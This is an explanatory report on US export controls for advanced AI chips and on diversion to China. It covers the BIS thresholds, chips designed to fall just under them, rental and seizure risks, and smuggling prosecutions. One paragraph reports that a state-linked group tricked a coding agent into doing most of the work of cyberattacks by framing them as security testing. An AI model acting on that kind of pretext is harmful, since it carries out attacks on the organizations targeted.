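# Export controls on AI chips and models, and the risk of diversion to China or seizure by authoritarian governments

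## What the controls are meant to prevent

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before sending the most powerful AI chips, or computers that contain them, to certain countries, companies or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. China has been the main target since October 2022. BIS has changed the rules several times since then, most recently in November 2026, so any description of what they allow applies only to the date it was written.

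A second worry is that a host government could in principle take over a data center that an American company builds abroad, along with everything in it. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An export license determines who may receive the chips, but it cannot control what a government does to the recipient years later.

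### Chips, data centers and models

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for games and other software, which requires doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Running an AI model mainly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which also consists of many small calculations that a GPU can do side by side. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the dominant maker, adapted the design to AI. In 2017 it added circuits called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, doing 64 paired multiplications and additions in each tick of the chip's clock.

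Large models need many GPUs. Manufacturers mount the GPUs in servers, which are computers that sit in racks and are used remotely. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, and Nvidia also sells a rack that joins 72. A data center is the building that holds the servers and the transformers, generators and cooling systems that keep them running. Large AI data centers often need gigawatts of electricity, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

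Developers use this equipment to train models and to run them. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its answers. Running it, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, while inference works better near users because distance adds delay. Brookings reports that inference and research appear to take a growing share of computing power, though forecasters disagree about how far that shift will go. The shift matters for export controls because a buyer who never trains a model can still use more chips to run more copies of someone else's.

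Chips, algorithms and data all drive AI progress, but chips are the easiest to count and withhold because they are physical objects that have to be made, sold and shipped. Algorithms and data sets can simply be copied. Chips also improve quickly, so a buyer cut off from new ones soon falls behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer limited to five-year-old designs has chips about eleven times slower than the newest. The buyer can make up the difference by using more chips, though they take more electricity and space, so regulators care about a buyer's total computing power as well as the speed of each chip.

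The stock is also concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries hold about nine tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI. They treat the United States and China as the producers of frontier models.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The EAR continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Shipping a chip from California to Singapore is an export. If the buyer later sends the chip to China, that is a re-export, which can require a second American license. Handing over a chip within one foreign country, which the regulations call a transfer (in-country), can also require a license. In its November 2026 rule, BIS treated some changes of use as transfers too, so an operator can need a license when its customers change, even if the chips never leave their racks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting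 GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

Many AI chips are made abroad. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, but the factories that make them are largely in Taiwan. To control such goods, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to a foreign-made product if the product itself, or the essential equipment of the plant it comes from, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so the rule reaches nearly all of them.

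BIS used the rule this way in October 2023, when it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all, to its Entity List of foreign bodies that may not receive controlled items without a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a BIS license to send chips to those companies. BIS added more foreign direct product rules in December 2024. When it rewrote the system in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the rule for advanced chips.

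Foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content are normally exempt from US export controls under the *de minimis* exception. BIS removed this exception for the new data center control, so a covered US chip remains controlled even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

The EAR apply to "items", which are commodities, software and technology, and computing time is not obviously any of these. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud access, and that Congress has not passed it. It is therefore unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of its newest rule.

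### Four ways of losing control

A government that the United States wants to keep away from frontier AI can gain access to it by moving chips, renting them, copying or using a model, or seizing a site.

Export law is best suited to preventing diversion, in which someone buys chips under a false description of the user or destination and sends them on. Brookings observes that stand-alone GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while a much larger product such as the Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. The safeguards are checking the buyer before the sale and checking afterwards that the chips are where they should be.

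Neither check is enough against renting. A Chinese company that rents computing time from a data center in Malaysia may use its own name, and the chips are at their declared location. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and much of that growth served customers in China who could not lawfully buy the chips but, it seemed, could lawfully rent them. The data center operator therefore has to know who its customers are and who owns them. The operator can cut off access by ending the contract, which a seller cannot do once chips have been smuggled, but the customer keeps what it has already computed, including any model trained on the rented chips.

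A model can be stolen without any chip changing hands. A spy or an insider who copies the file containing its weights can run the model on any suitable hardware he has. An adversary may also be able to use the model through the developer's service, without the weights. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group had tricked the agent by presenting the job as defensive security testing. A user can also train a second model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation. Developers use computer security to protect the weights, and they screen accounts and their activity to protect the service.

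Governments can also legally restrict who may use a model, but these restrictions can affect people they don't target. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

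Seizure can happen even when the exporter had a license, the operator was honest, and the chips went where they were supposed to go. The host government takes control of chips already in its country, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop. It can do this without sending soldiers. Brookings describes legal powers that let a state compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and the bargaining power that comes from hosting something too expensive to move. Protection has to come before a seizure, from decisions about what to build and keep in a given country, and from technical measures that make the site worth less to whoever takes it.

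A physical attack on a data center deprives the owner of computing power but, unlike diversion or seizure, does not give that power to the attacker. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East.

A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about another. In its November 2026 rule, BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it regards as diversion risks, but exempted recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments. The exemption is reasonable if the concern is smuggling, since an American company has a lot to lose at home. But it does not protect against seizure by a host government, which can take an American-owned building as easily as any other.

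### From October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS released the first rule in the present series. It covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarizes it.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened these controls. From 17 November 2023 a license requirement also covered companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It applied wherever in the world such a company operated.
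- 13 January 2025: In its last week the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license system for advanced chips with a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers, which Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2025) sets out. Eighteen allies, among them Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits. About 120 countries faced caps on the quantity they could import. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could receive none. Small orders had an exemption of their own, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs per customer per year.
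- 13 May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) records the official reasons: harm to American innovation and to relations with other countries. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months.
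- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip stronger than those China could then lawfully buy, to Chinese customers. On 13 January 2026 BIS followed with a rule under which it reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. BIS attached conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese buyer. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change in policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.
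- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China was still in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the doubt to the abandonment of the Diffusion Rule. How many chips went to such companies during the year of doubt is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.
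- 16 November 2026: BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network. (Its own press release bears the date of the 15th.) The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It includes the data center control and the five-country license requirement, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, tiers and model-weight control included. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

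BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said of the latest rule that such chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has defended controlled H200 sales to China as good for the American technology industry. Chip companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule. Woodward and Rogoyski object on behalf of countries that have no frontier developer, arguing that access Washington can withdraw within days is itself a security risk for them.

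## Working out whether a chip needs an export license

Whether an AI chip needs an export license depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it, who owns the recipient, and what the recipient will do with it. The exporter has to check all five, because any one of them can make a license necessary. For example, a top Nvidia chip doesn't need a license just because it is going to Germany, but it does need one if the buyer is part of a Chinese corporate group.

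BIS's interim final rule changed several of the answers when it took effect on 19 November 2026, the day President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting does not appear to have changed the rule, since Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, still describes it as in effect. Morrison Foerster notes that goods already on their way had a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

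### What the chip is

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products belong under a different entry, for example because they encrypt data. In October 2023, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to identify products in those entries that also meet the AI chip thresholds.

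The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, without doubling it.

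Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that TPP uses a chip's ordinary, "dense" speed. Many datasheets advertise a speed for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip a share of zeros. This is often double the dense figure, so it is easy to use the wrong number. They add that a chip that works at several bit lengths can have several TPP values, and the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same.

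The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4.

ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density is at least 5.92.
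- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

(A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.)

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first limit. For the B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, TPP depends on the bit length. At 16 bits the chip performs about 2,250 trillion dense operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000. At 4 bits it performs about 14,000 trillion, for a TPP of 56,000. The exporter has to use the 4-bit figure. The 3.54-fold gap mentioned earlier is the ratio of that figure to the TPP of the H200, which computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

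A license exception lets an exporter ship without an individual license if the shipment meets certain conditions. Two exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), are available for data center chips under 3A090.b but not for those under 3A090.a. For some shipments, the exporter has to notify BIS first. When BIS revised these exceptions in April 2024, it noted that other parts of the EAR rule them out for embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran.

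The rules are less strict for gaming hardware. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, it falls under 3A090.a, but license exceptions NAC and ACA are available.

A foundry's customer may have reason to understate what a chip can do, so BIS makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. A foundry can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a chip designer that BIS has approved, or from one that qualifies as "authorized". It can also overcome the presumption by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It may estimate that number by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter.

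Authorized status was meant to be a temporary step toward approval. From 31 December 2026, a designer can keep it only by applying for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS moved that date from 13 April 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The November rule narrowed the other ways to overcome the presumption. It also requires foundries and packagers to get a license for any 3A090.a chip from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chip is going. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

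### Chips built to fit under the line

When a threshold is published, chip designers know exactly how much they have to remove. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an input/output data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to that of the A100 and H100. Nvidia had lowered the data rate and, in the H800, also the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and wrote software to work around the slower links.

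In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, which brought both chips under control. It also introduced performance density to address another way around a TPP limit, which is to sell several small chips in place of one large one. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one below the floor of 1,600, and a buyer would then have to wire together ten times as many chips.

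Nvidia designed a new set of chips around the new limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the H20, L20 and L2 as the fastest it could still export. Working out their figures from Nvidia's published speeds and the sizes of the dies shows how closely they fit:

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
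| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | Two dies | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither; TPP just under 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 × 16 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Neither; density just under 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 × 16 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Neither; TPP just under 1,600 |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the 3A090.b threshold. The chip also has to be large, because the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would raise its performance density above 3.2. The density limits therefore make a legal chip expensive, since the seller has to use a lot of silicon for little computing power.

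But TPP and density both leave out memory. The speed of running a finished model often depends less on how fast a chip calculates than on how fast it can fetch the model's weights. Nvidia did not reduce memory speed in the H20, which moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, against roughly 3,350 for the standard H100. The H20 could therefore suit a buyer who wants to serve a model to many users, even though it scores low on the regulatory measures.

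BIS responded with an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a specified export needs a license without first changing the general rule. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government now required a license to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the bandwidth of its memory or of its connections to other chips. That summer the administration changed course, and Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict the A100 and H100 in August 2022, some weeks before the first general rule.

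BIS can issue a letter quickly and aim it at a product that meets every published limit, so an exporter who finds that a chip falls outside 3A090 still has to check whether a letter covers it. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and a competitor or reseller may not know what it contains. Under its newest control, BIS can also tell a company that particular items need a license because of the risk that they will end up in a restricted data center, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

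### Where the chip is going

Exporting an advanced chip to any of about 45 countries requires a license whoever the recipient is, except that some recipients in the most recently added countries are exempt. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that were on the list before November. These are the countries in the EAR groups that BIS uses for national security concerns (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the members of D:5, which include Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua as well as better-known adversaries. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules name it separately and treat it the same way.

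An older copy of ECCN 3A090 may give the wrong answer. The version BIS printed in February 2025 shows a worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule and no longer applies.

The five countries added in November are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would go on to other places. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

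The exemption for American recipients in these five countries covers an ultimate consignee (the party that finally takes delivery) or end user whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption comes with a reporting requirement. Katten says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter or other supplier of the chips must file them. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can therefore receive chips that a Malaysian-owned competitor cannot get without a license.

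The United Arab Emirates has its own licensing terms. BIS amended its country groups in the UAE's favor in July 2026, and according to Legal 500, the November rule preserves that treatment. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a license, but BIS reviews applications under a presumption of approval, meaning it expects to approve them unless it finds a reason not to. No license is needed if the consignee and every end user are on a list of approved companies. Holland & Knight lists the UAE license among the November rule's new requirements, but it agrees with Legal 500 on what exporters have to do now.

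The same license requirement can amount to a formality or a ban, depending on the presumption BIS applies when it reviews applications. Most advanced chips for China face a presumption of denial, the opposite of the UAE's treatment. Case-by-case review falls between the two, with BIS starting from no declared preference.

### The recipient, its owner and its plans

A chip can need a license even when its destination is permitted, because several rules apply to particular people and companies wherever they are. The best known is the Entity List. Other rules cover military and military-intelligence users, and uses connected with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

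The AI chip rule with the widest reach is the 2023 worldwide license requirement for companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The exporter has to trace ownership to the ultimate parent, since a buyer in Frankfurt with a German name may belong to a holding company in Shanghai. BIS reviews license applications for these companies under a presumption of denial.

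The November rule came with an interpretation that makes this older requirement broader than many companies had thought. The regulation covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in one of these places, and BIS now says those words have always covered more than deliveries to such a company. According to Holland & Knight, they also cover a sale in which a Chinese company buys through someone else, and a data center where a Chinese company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that took a narrower view to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable, understandably, since BIS itself had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

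Ownership can also matter when the parent is on the Entity List. In 2025 BIS applied some of its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates as well, then suspended the change for a year. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". Before selling to an affiliate of a listed company, an exporter now has to check whether BIS extended the suspension.

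Finally, the exporter checks how the chips will be used. It needs a license to send them to a data center in any country if it knows that the site gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. This control applies in addition to the country rules. It covers American-owned data centers in the five added countries, and the UAE's favorable terms do not override it.

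### H200-class chips for China

Until January 2026 an application to send an H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for exporters who can certify a list of conditions:

- **Performance:** The chip's TPP is below 21,000, and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.
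- **Volume:** The total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply:** The sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States, or take foundry capacity away from chips for them.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tests every shipment there before export. It may test a sample, which it chooses itself.
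- **Users:** The chips are not for military or weapons use. The exporter describes how the Chinese recipient screens its customers, and lists any who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- **Security:** The exporter describes the physical security at the recipient's site. If the recipient rents out the chips, it must not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

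BIS appears to have set the performance ceiling to fit products that already existed. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has about 20,900 and 6,000, just inside both limits. The B300 is far outside them. The memory limit is an improvement on the 3A090 thresholds because it covers bandwidth, the quality that made the H20 attractive.

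A company could still be tempted to design a chip that falls just under the ceiling. The volume condition makes that harder because it limits a product's sales to China to half of its American sales. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no American sales, so its limit would be zero. The rule's summary also restricts the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the list of certifications does not repeat that restriction.

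Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the government approved H200 sales on condition that it collects 25 per cent of their value. Neither the review policy nor the certifications in the BIS text include this payment, so an exporter could meet every condition in the regulation and still owe the money under some other arrangement.

The policy on H200 sales to China applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to a Chinese company's data center outside China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This makes some sense if the aim is for every chip to pass through an American laboratory first, but it leaves BIS relying on what happens in buildings its officers cannot freely enter.

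The weak point of the conditions is that BIS depends largely on information the Chinese recipient gives the exporter to know who the remote users are and what happens to trained models. It can check the performance, test results and sales figures in the United States. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but that estimate gives little indication of how many chips would be exported.

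The change is large for a buyer even after adjusting for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a dollar spent on the B300 bought 5.16 times as much total processing performance (TPP) as a dollar spent on the H20, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on the H200.

### One shipment from start to finish

Suppose that in December 2026 an American manufacturer wants to sell 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to a company that runs a data center in Malaysia.

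The manufacturer starts with the chip. The H100's TPP of 15,824 is above 4,800, so the chip meets 3A090.a. The servers therefore fall under 4A090 or one of the ".z" paragraphs. The exceptions for gaming hardware don't apply because Nvidia designed the H100 for data centers.

The servers are going to Malaysia, and exports there have required a license since 19 November. If the buyer or its ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States, the manufacturer could file reports instead of getting a license. If the servers were going to Japan, the destination would not be an obstacle. If they were going to the UAE, the manufacturer would not need a license as long as the buyer and all the end users were on the approved list. Otherwise, it would have to apply for one, with a good chance of approval.

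Next the manufacturer checks the buyer and everyone else in the transaction against the Entity List and the rules on military users, and finds nothing. It then checks who owns the buyer. The owner is a Singapore company, which belongs to a family there, so the headquarters rule does not apply. If the Singapore company were a subsidiary of a Shenzhen group, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, as it would have before November.

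Finally, the manufacturer checks how the chips will be used. The buyer rents out its servers, so the manufacturer asks who the customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power each receives. It has to count the chips already in the data center and at any linked sites along with the new ones. If the buyer refuses to answer, the manufacturer is presumed under the November rule to know of a restricted use.

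In this case the answers are satisfactory, and the manufacturer applies for a license because of the destination alone. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, require a purchase order with the application, though the order can be conditional on BIS's approval. The manufacturer also has to state the aggregate TPP, which for 512 chips at 15,824 each is about 8.1 million. BIS will generally license only the quantity in the purchase order, so a later order for more servers will need another application.

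## Checking the buyer, and how chips have been diverted to China

The Malaysian sale could go ahead because the buyer gave satisfactory answers. An exporter can work out a chip's performance from a datasheet, but it relies mostly on the buyer to disclose who owns the company and what it will do with the servers. Someone who wants the chips for China has good reason to lie. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have brought several cases alleging that people used false documents to get AI hardware to China.

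Prosecutors have not yet proved most of what these indictments allege. A court can convict a defendant who pleads guilty, but his plea does not settle the case against anyone charged alongside him.

### What counts as knowing

Under the EAR, a seller "knows" that chips are going to China if he is certain of it or is aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from his behavior, for example if he ignores facts in front of him or deliberately avoids learning them. So a seller who suspects that a buyer in Kuala Lumpur is fronting for one in Shenzhen, and decides not to ask, is in much the same legal position as one who has seen papers showing that the chips will be shipped on to Shenzhen.

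BIS can impose a civil penalty on an exporter who ships a chip without the license required for its destination, even if it was an honest mistake. The exporter's knowledge matters more when the license requirement depends on what the recipient will do, as with the November data center control. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted willfully. False leases and relabeled boxes are good evidence of that, which may be why prosecutors describe them at such length in indictments.

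The duty to investigate is narrower than the definition might suggest. Under the know-your-customer guidance that BIS attaches to the EAR, an exporter can generally accept what a customer tells it if nothing about the sale is suspicious. If there is a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, the exporter has to look into it. If it cannot find a satisfactory explanation, it should either drop the sale or put all the facts before BIS. It also may not protect itself by discouraging its sales staff from passing on bad news. The published red flags include these:

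- The customer is reluctant to say what the product is for.
- The product does not fit the customer's business. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.
- The customer has little or no business history.
- The customer offers cash for something expensive that buyers would normally finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for other people's goods.
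- The shipping route or the packaging makes no sense for the stated destination.

In May 2025 BIS added guidance specific to AI chips, warning exporters about data centers that cannot confirm they have the power, cooling and space to run the equipment. This is one of the more useful warnings because an electricity connection is harder to fake than company stationery.

In a Florida case that closely resembles the bakery's, prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of GPUs bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). They say the company had never completed a real-estate deal.

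The November rule requires more of exporters supplying foreign data centers than the general guidance does. National Law Review explains that BIS now expects an exporter to collect and keep records of how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone from China or another restricted country indirectly owns or controls them. The exporter must also tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later begins giving such customers restricted access. BIS can inspect these records afterwards, but much of the information in them still comes from the buyer.

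### A shell company near Houston

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty to smuggling, so the main facts of their case are no longer in dispute. When the US Attorney in Houston announced the conviction in December 2025, he called it the first in an AI diversion case.

According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and did nothing with it for ten years. In October 2024 he began ordering Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Over about seven months, working from a vacant office suite, he and the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. Although he had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the United States without a license, he shipped them through Singapore and Malaysia under false descriptions. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million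 worth reached China.

The US Attorney said Hao Global "was a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources," according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The money came from more than $50 million in wire transfers tied to China, some of it from a Hong Kong logistics company.

The supplier was selling to an American company at an American address, so checking the destination would have found nothing. But checking the customer's business history should have raised suspicion, because a firm with no trading record had placed orders worth more than $100 million. A visit to its office would have added to the doubt. Hsu's signed promise offered little protection, since a smuggler will sign whatever the supplier requires.

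### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest American case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

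The alleged scheme ran through an intermediary in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of Company-1 to order servers as if the company would use them itself. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

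Company-1, the intermediary, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often misreport that figure as the value of the servers diverted. Prosecutors give a figure for the diversion only between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

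In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the warehouse held non-working replicas. They say the defendants set out thousands of replicas over the course of the scheme.

Some of the same dummy servers were allegedly used again in December 2025, during a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in the manufacturer's boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list can miss dummies with matching stickers, but could detect them by picking a machine and asking to see it running.

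Sun, the only one of the three to admit guilt so far, pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March indictment contained all of these charges except obstruction. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

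Liaw denies the charges (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, April 2026). In June the court postponed his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). EconoTimes reported in December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

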